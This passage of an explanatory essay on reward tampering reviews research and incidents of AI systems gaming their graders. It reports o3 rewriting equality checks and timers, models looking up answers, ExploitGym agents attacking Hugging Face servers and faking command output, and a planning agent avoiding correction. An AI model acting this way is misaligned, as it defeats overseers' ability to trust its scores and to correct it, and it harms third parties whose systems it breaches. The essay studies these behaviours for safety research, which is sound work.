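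They built two simple environments to check whether an algorithm keeps such incentives hidden. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly 0 next time. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error and removes the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

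The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward immediately but reduces the reward on the next step by 1. The agent has a discount rate of 0, so its designers intend it to ignore the next step and defect. If the agent mostly cooperates, the algorithm has failed the test.

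Ordinary gradient descent and REINFORCE passed the tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the hyperparameters. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but large populations often failed both tests, especially when the intervals were short.

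One reason is that the outer loop compares learners over a longer period than a single step, so it favours learners that made their own task easier. But some populations failed even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also favours agents that are cooperating now because they probably cooperated on the previous step too, so their reward tends to be higher.

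This correlation can cause a failure without any outer loop. Another experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, again with a discount rate of 0. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But if the agent nearly always repeats its previous action, the averages approach −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. In three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, so a discount rate of 0 was not enough to make it behave myopically.

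A method called context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from the changes one learner makes. But with ten learners and an outer loop acting after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where a small network predicted which article a user would click. Showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster and shifted their interests further. Population-based training increased these shifts only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping didn't work well here.

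In these environments, the unwanted strategy is easy to find by chance, since the learner only has to choose between two actions or predict a number above 0.5. An outer loop can spread such a strategy even when gradient descent pushes against it, but the loop can't copy a break-in that no learner has carried out.

Researchers also act as an outer loop, because they abandon training methods that earn little reward and publish the ones that earn a lot. The discussion of the online essay *reward is the optimization target of capabilities* covers the case of Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method whose designers worked hard to make it effective. One participant thought human selection was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

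### When training goes straight to a degenerate optimum

Some degenerate optima are easy for gradient descent to find. The first section described a classifier that learned from unlabeled pairs of photographs and could get a perfect score by giving the same output for everything. Chen and He (2020) observed a real network doing this in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*.

Their method, SimSiam, takes an image and makes two altered versions of it, for example by cropping it differently. An encoder network turns each version into a list of numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. A small prediction network then turns these into $p_1$ and $p_2$, which should match the encoder's output for the other version. The loss is

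$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p_1, z_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(p_2, z_1)$$

where $D$ is −1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The lowest possible loss is therefore −1. An encoder and predictor that always output the same list can reach it, but that list contains no information about the image.

To prevent this, SimSiam uses a "stop-gradient" step, which treats $z_2$ in the first term and $z_1$ in the second as constants when computing the weight updates. The network learns to move its prediction toward the encoder's output, but gets no signal to move that output toward the prediction.

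Chen and He trained the network with and without this step on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and kept everything else the same. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs.

| Training | Result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With stop-gradient | Outputs stay spread out | 67.7% |
| Without stop-gradient | Loss quickly reaches −1 and outputs become constant | 0.1% |

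Random guessing would also achieve an accuracy of 0.1%. The stop-gradient step doesn't change the value of the loss for any network, so constant outputs still score −1 in both rows and are still a degenerate optimum. The step changes the direction in which the weights move, and training no longer ends at that optimum.

Removing the prediction network also makes the outputs collapse again. Without it, $p_1 = z_1$ and $p_2 = z_2$, so stop-gradient halves the gradient of this loss without changing its direction. Chen and He suggest that SimSiam is solving a different problem, alternating between improving the network and updating a target for each image.

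Gradient descent finds this optimum easily because making the outputs slightly more alike reduces the loss slightly, so there is a downhill path all the way to constant outputs. It would almost never find the sorting-office break-in, which brings no reward until the agent has completed all five steps.

More recent work has tried to explain collapse mathematically. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly, and finds that stop-gradient allows stable solutions in which different classes stay apart. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) studies networks that predict the representation of one part of an input from another. In its theory, one force builds up useful differences between outputs and another shrinks them. The network learns if the first force is stronger and collapses if it is weaker. In a linear version of the theory, seven common ways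 to prevent collapse all work by changing the ratio of the two forces.

Designers can also change the loss so that constant outputs no longer score best. *ViTAMINS* (2026) describes methods that push apart the outputs for different images and methods that penalise outputs whose components all vary together. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) adds a term that keeps the outputs varied, so training doesn't need stop-gradient. Many methods need to compare a large batch of images at each step. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) instead maintains a separate set of representations for the whole dataset, which prevents collapse even when each batch contains only one image.

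### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022, Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. He was writing about methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without building a model of the environment. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward.

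Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is presumably processing things like where the rubbish is and how to pick it up. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, so the robot gets better at recognising rubbish and more inclined to put it away. On this view, reward changes an agent whether or not the agent wants it.

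The robot might later learn that the button causes these changes. Turner doesn't think it would then want to press the button itself, because by that point its motives concern rubbish, and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. Similarly, he thinks people usually don't wirehead because it would conflict with things they already care about.

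Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that care mainly about reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as it favours getting reward.

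He concludes that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead explain how a given reward would shape an agent's thinking. He accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, because AIXI maximises reward by definition, but he doubts that this matters for real systems.

Turner's argument works best if an agent develops other motives before it understands reward. He suggests keeping the reward button away from the robot until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. If the robot pressed the button by accident early in training, the same process that taught it to pick up rubbish would teach it to press the button.

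### Is tampering too complicated to learn?

Richard Ngo reaches a similar conclusion in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. He treats tampering as a separate kind of failure, because if an agent learns to hack a badly secured reward, it isn't clear whether the reward or the training is at fault. But he doesn't expect tampering to be an important reason why agents learn bad goals, because he thinks it is complicated enough that only an already misaligned agent would do it. He makes an exception for agents that learn to manipulate their human supervisors during a training episode, which resembles other kinds of misbehaviour.

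The five-step break-in supports Ngo, because an agent acting at random would almost never complete it. But the difficulty of tampering depends on how the computer is set up. If the reward comes from a test file the agent has permission to edit, one command might be enough.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, considers easier routes like this in the *Appendices* to an essay on how AI systems might take over. She imagines a company using human ratings to train an advanced AI called Alex. Alex might edit the log of its actions before the raters see it, change the rating website so that a thumbs down counts as a thumbs up, or bribe an employee. Cotra argues that if Alex tried something like this even once, as an experiment, the high reward would immediately strengthen whatever inclination led to it.

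We can estimate the size of this effect with REINFORCE. Suppose an agent tampers 0.1% of the time when it has the chance, it usually gets a reward of 0.9, and the step size is 0.1. A single success raises the probability of tampering to about 0.101% if the largest reward the agent can store is 1, and to about 95% if it is 100. A low cap therefore slows this kind of learning and also reduces the reward from tampering. This estimate treats tampering as a single choice with one adjustable number. Many real training methods limit how far one update can go, so they would need more successes.

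Cotra considers this more speculative than her main argument about AI systems exploiting human biases. Good opportunities to hack the rating system may be rare, and ordinary ways of getting high ratings may be easier. People who discovered such a hack would also be alarmed and penalize Alex heavily. But she doubts that a later penalty would always undo what Alex had already learned.

She also puts the burden of proof on people who, like Turner, expect a capable model not to pursue reward. In her view, they are claiming that gradient descent consistently falls short of the best policy in a particular way, so they should be able to predict what it finds instead. For example, they might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones. She says many successful predictions of this kind would change her mind.

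Turner would probably not accept this burden, since a robot that cares about rubbish can get as much reward in training as one that cares about reward. Cotra's test can't distinguish the two when they behave identically, so one would have to find a situation in which they act differently.

### Models that already know about reward

Some AI systems can discover a hack without trying actions at random. An agent that plans ahead using a model of its environment might predict, before it has edited any files, that editing one would raise its score. If it chooses plans by their predicted reward, reward is its optimisation target by design, and Turner's argument doesn't apply. He thinks AIXI works this way, but not necessarily every system that plans. For instance, a game-playing program that searches through moves may use a neural network to judge positions, and the network's learned evaluations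 may differ from the reward.

In 2022, Turner argued that an agent early in training has no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. He later acknowledged that this argument doesn't work for language models, because they have read about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already reasons about what its grader will check, and this helps it get a high score, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it.

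Training can strengthen a hack that is easy to find. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) raised one model's rate of cheating on impossible programming tasks from 3% to 38% by training it where cheating was rewarded. Turner replies that cheating on a test isn't the same as wanting reward. A model that writes the expected answers directly into its code has found an unintended way to pass, but it may have no interest in the reward that the computer then records.

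A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the*, an essay that defends this distinction, agrees that OpenAI's o3 model probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could. o3 seems to want to "solve the task", at least in some programming settings. But "the task" can include tampering with the code that tests the solution, so that goal is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intended. The commenter worries that a model determined to solve such tasks by any means could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimiser.

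### Measuring whether models follow the grader

To find out whether a model is pursuing reward, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what the designers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour.

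The researchers gave the model false beliefs through further training. They didn't tell it about the grader in its instructions because a capable model might recognise this as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as though the belief were true. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation.

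Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers one style of Python code, and the model starts using it. The model might use that style because the grader prefers it, or because it inferred that users prefer it too. To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses style A more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

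Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame this on how that version was trained, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

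They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run for o3 that used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less across checkpoints. This makes it less likely that the trend appeared only because later checkpoints absorb documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

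They also tested whether the model would break a promise, which is more serious than code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its programming task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task.

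| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it learned the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it learned the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested only the first case might have thought training had made the model more trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

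Learning to cheat also made models more sensitive to the grader. On one style choice, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests increased its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

There are also signs that models represent graders internally without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, changed the model's behaviour and reduced its reward in training.

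These results are strong evidence that language models sometimes learn about the process that scores them, not just about their tasks. But they don't show that the models pursue reward for its own sake. A model might also follow the grader to avoid being changed by training, or to protect some other goal, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations. The results also come mostly from programming tasks, and the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training.

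Turner says his prediction would be proven wrong if a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning met two conditions. It would have to choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the stored value or deceiving whoever assigns it. The late o3 checkpoint broke a promise so that it could finish its programming task. It believed the grader rewarded finishing, so it never had to choose between finishing the task and getting the reward.

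## Have trained AI systems hacked their own scores?

Language models have often earned good scores without doing the task. In most known cases, the model finds the answer somewhere or satisfies a poorly written check, without changing the scoring code. Sometimes it changes the test or the timer. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on another company's servers, apparently to learn how an automatic scorer worked.

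Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests that researchers run on a model after training it. An evaluation score doesn't normally change the model's weights, so a model earns no reward for cheating on an evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, raises this caution in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It thinks models learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and also cheat on evaluations because these resemble the training tasks.

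### Looking up the answer

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes two ways a model can cheat without attacking the scorer. In "solution contamination", the model gets information that gives the answer away. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search the center's old evaluation transcripts for both.

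| Benchmark | What models did | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting a known flaw) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

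These are lower bounds, because they include only successful cheating that the tool found. Disabling a check is closer to tampering than the other examples, where the scoring code worked as written.

Counting failed attempts gives much higher rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models hacking tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters called a flag, and didn't prompt any of them to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or prohibited action to take a shortcut to the goal. Another AI model read the transcripts and marked each run that included cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

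| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If every model had about 475 runs, chance could explain the differences among the OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between 14.1% and 7.8%. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the task, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

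These figures are also lower bounds, and asking the models about their cheating wouldn't have made them much more accurate. When AISI did ask, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40%.

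### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software for running agents. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

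| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. But leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable. It relied partly on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

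### Searching when there is nothing to find

A model that looks up an answer may only be taking advantage of a badly prepared test. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models would still search for answers that had been removed. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, and each was a bug fix or a small new feature. The projects had already made these changes, so the answers existed elsewhere. Gui cut off the internet, deleted every later version of the code from the computer and allowed the models only to read files.

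Nine models each tried every task three times with the same tools and instructions. Gui counted a model as attempting to cheat if it searched for later versions of the code or for hidden tests. Ordinary browsing of a project's history and remembering the fix from training didn't count.

Nearly all of the eight models from DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, MiMo and MiniMax searched for answers on many of the tasks. One DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the real fix might still be somewhere on the machine. It searched the project's storage, tried to reach the internet and then searched the rest of the disk. A GLM model remembered that a fix existed, tried to download it, and worked out its own when the download failed. No model searched for the answer on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file type to a description.

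The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline. The only thing it did on Gui's list was inspect the installed packages during a task about software that wouldn't build, which Gui considers normal engineering. But AISI caught the slightly older Opus 4.7 cheating on hacking tasks, so a clean record on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

Gui recorded whether each behaviour occurred in any of the three attempts, so the results don't give a rate per run. The most serious category also includes listing the contents of system folders, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons, but the DeepSeek model's reasoning makes its purpose clear. Gui thinks models learned to search for answers from training tasks where the answers were accessible. That would explain why they keep searching when there is nothing to find, but the experiment didn't examine how the models were trained.

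### Satisfying a careless check

Most known cases involve programming, partly because programmers can easily write automatic tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In each, the model can score highly by doing something its users and developers wouldn't want.

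For example, a model acting as a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. A customer service model must send every customer a rating link, but it can protect its rating by not sending the link to rude customers. In a data-entry task, the model must summarise an article from a file that turns out to be empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring code for this task, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

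Every leading model tested gamed its score at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. A made-up summary is clearly not what the user wanted, but the results from two other settings are harder to interpret. In one multiple-choice setting, the researchers told the model that a particular wrong answer would score highest, and a model might have taken this as an instruction. In the customer service setting, the rate is how much more often the model withheld the link from rude customers than from friendly ones, with negative differences recorded as zero. Chance alone would give an unbiased model a rate slightly above zero on average.

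Unclear instructions also make cheating more common. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, tested three commercial programming agents on problems with clear and ambiguous descriptions. All three hacked their scores on some clear problems but did so far more often on ambiguous ones. If a problem has two reasonable interpretations and the tests accept only one, even a careful programmer can't be sure of passing without looking at the tests.

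### Changing the test

Some of the best examples of tampering within a task come from OpenAI's o3. In one METR test, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with the correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also stopped the timer from waiting for the chip to finish, so the program appeared to run almost instantly.

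In another case, o3 changed the test for whether two results were equal so that it always returned true, which meant any output would have counted as correct. In a programming contest task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that reported success whatever the program did. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar equality trick, among other hacks, in a November 2025 paper on reward hacking in training.

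These are real examples of a score fixed at a constant. For the digit classifier, the equivalent would be to change the comparison so that a 3 counted as equal to a 7. The recorded score would then be perfect whatever the classifier answered, as if a program had overwritten the stored loss with 0. But o3 changed the score for a single task in an evaluation, not the reward from its own training.

METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% or more of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also have been harder.

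To find hacks on RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run on the tasks where it had found hacking. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to check. Together, the two methods found five hacks by an older model. The flagging model missed one of these and the search for high scores missed two, so the real rates could be considerably higher.

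METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, which suggests that it hadn't misunderstood what the user wanted. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes. On one task, asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. In another version, METR told o3 that the results would help scientists with real-world research, and it still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR warns that o3 might have recognised this scenario as artificial.

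People who took the same tests could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. The comparison isn't perfect, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few of them did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started testing models on ExploitGym, where an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. The main models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

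Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used to break in. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually did so, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its servers.

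Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw.

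To get around this check, some agents tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with a version that had a flaw they could exploit. Others tried to alter the transcripts or tamper with the grading. The agents attacked Hugging Face to find other ExploitGym runs stored there that might show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI had never switched on the check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

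OpenAI gave a somewhat different motive in its August technical report, saying that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that the agents already had the flags, though some did ask on the message board for material about their tasks. METR's evidence is also limited, because METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

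The agents falsified some records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked the output of a command. These were all small tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be referring to different logs, but their accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing which. By 13 July, the end of the period that METR investigated, the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

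### Hacks that earned reward in training

OpenAI also looked for the origins of this behaviour in training, where a good score does change the weights. It describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs, but it found a way into the environment where the copy was stored, copied the answer and received a positive reward.

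Another agent had to publish a post with a specific update time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator access to the computer and changed the time. This also earned a positive reward. The agent had followed the instruction exactly, but the reward strengthened its tendency to break into a computer when the normal tools didn't work.

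Both agents got real reward for unwanted behaviour without changing the stored reward. In the terms used for the sorting office, they gamed the score. OpenAI gives no example of an agent overwriting the reward that its training code used.

OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning from past training and found that cheating had become more common during the runs that led to the incident. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. Attempts to probe the surrounding computers also increased. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, increased sharply. OpenAI may have missed some cases, because GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning often left out its cheating in AISI's tests.

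A smaller experiment, *Countdown-Code* (2026), trained small open models with reinforcement learning and compared the recorded reward with a separate "true reward", which measured how well the models were really doing the task. In two of the Qwen models that learned to cheat, the true reward stopped rising when cheating began, and in two others it fell. Other models had the opportunity to cheat but didn't learn to.

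Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each consisting of an earlier model and a version with additional training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later version gamed its score more often in every pair.

| Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT | OLMo-3-32B-Think |

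The increases ranged from 32% for the OLMo pair to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10% to 27% of runs would count as 170%. Averaged over the settings, gaming increased by 301% in programming tasks and 43% in the others. This fits the idea that models learn to cheat on tasks like those in their training. All eight had seen training data on mathematics or programming, and the reinforcement learning relied heavily on problems with automatic checks. But some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to cheat on the more complicated tasks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness to cheat.

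In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether small hacks could lead to worse ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite that paper and the 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues as showing that rewarding a model for certain hacks can make it behave worse in other ways. They also cite evidence that easily hacked rewards can make models more likely to sabotage code or human oversight.

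### How close is this to an optimal policy?

None of these models was close to optimal. A policy that maximized ExploitGym's recorded score would have submitted the flag it already had. The agents instead spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and some broke their own runs in the process.

The models tended to cheat when the optimality argument would lead us to expect it. In the sorting office, breaking in was worthwhile only if honest work earned little enough compared with the largest reward the agent could store. Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, so a successful hack is worthwhile however long it takes. A model that can complete its task perfectly has nothing to gain from hacking.

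OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The models in Gui's experiment also searched for answers mostly on harder tasks, and some models in *Countdown-Code* began cheating when they stopped improving at the real task.

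But a simpler explanation also fits this pattern. A persistent model that can't find an honest solution will keep trying other things, and some of those will be hacks. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more time to reason. Longer reasoning may help an agent discover that cheating raises its score, or it may just give the agent time to try more things.

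The optimality argument also suggests that an agent will protect a hack from anyone who might undo it. The ExploitGym agents tried to hide how they had obtained their flags, but only from the automatic scorer. In the cases METR saw, they never said they were altering transcripts to deceive people. They also made little effort to keep their plans out of their written reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it.

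AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, though one might expect more capable models to cheat more if models were getting closer to an optimal policy. AISI thinks that training methods matter a lot. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less, though this may be because they could solve more of the problems honestly and would still cheat on harder ones. Developers also train models not to cheat, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of capability. METR adds that visible misbehaviour could fall because models have learned to avoid detection.

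Some of the ExploitGym agents acted against their own scores by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks but would give other agents useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to volunteer unless it had given up on passing. Agents recruiting volunteers sometimes argued that the volunteers were unlikely to pass anyway. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because they were inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

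None of these agents tried to give itself the maximum score forever, as the sorting-office agent would. This is weak evidence that they wouldn't try it elsewhere, because an evaluation ends after one task, so there are no later rewards to protect.

Most of the hacks were also easy to find. Reading a scoring file or searching for a newer version of some code takes a few commands, so a model could stumble on such a hack in training and get rewarded. The Hugging Face attack was much longer, and an agent choosing actions at random would almost certainly never have found it. OpenAI's findings suggest that training had rewarded smaller pieces of it, including probing the surrounding computers and leaving notes for other agents. Because the models could plan, they could combine these habits into an attack they had never carried out in training.

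## How can the incentive to tamper be removed?

The sorting office could encrypt the reward and lock up the computer that stores it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect defences like these to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. Better security makes a break-in slower, but a successful one still gives the agent just as much reward. Designers can instead change the objective so that the agent gains nothing by tampering, or change the training procedure so that it doesn't teach the agent to tamper.

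### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent that plans ahead usually predicts the rewards it will record later, so editing the reward function looks like a good plan. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative called current-RF (reward function) optimisation, in which the agent predicts what the world will be like under each plan and scores that outcome with the reward function it has now. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

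At step $k$, the quantity the agent maximises changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in force at that step.

Suppose the sorting-office agent could spend five steps editing the code so that it counts every label as right. With a discount rate of 0.99, honest work is still worth 90. If the agent edits the code and then stops labelling, the plan is worth 0, because the current reward function gives it nothing for the later steps. If it edits the code and then goes back to honest work, the plan is worth about 85.6, because the agent has lost five steps of work. The optimal policy is now to leave the code alone.

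But an agent like this might resist legitimate corrections. If it expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function it has by then, it has a reason to keep the current one. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, where the initial reward function wrongly rewards collecting rocks, an optimal agent of this kind collects rocks and avoids the user who would correct the reward function.

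Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that ignores this effect and plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It gains nothing by avoiding the user or by stepping on the parameter squares, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. However, it also won't protect its reward function from accidents. It can also act inconsistently, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds.

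This result assumes that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might edit it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

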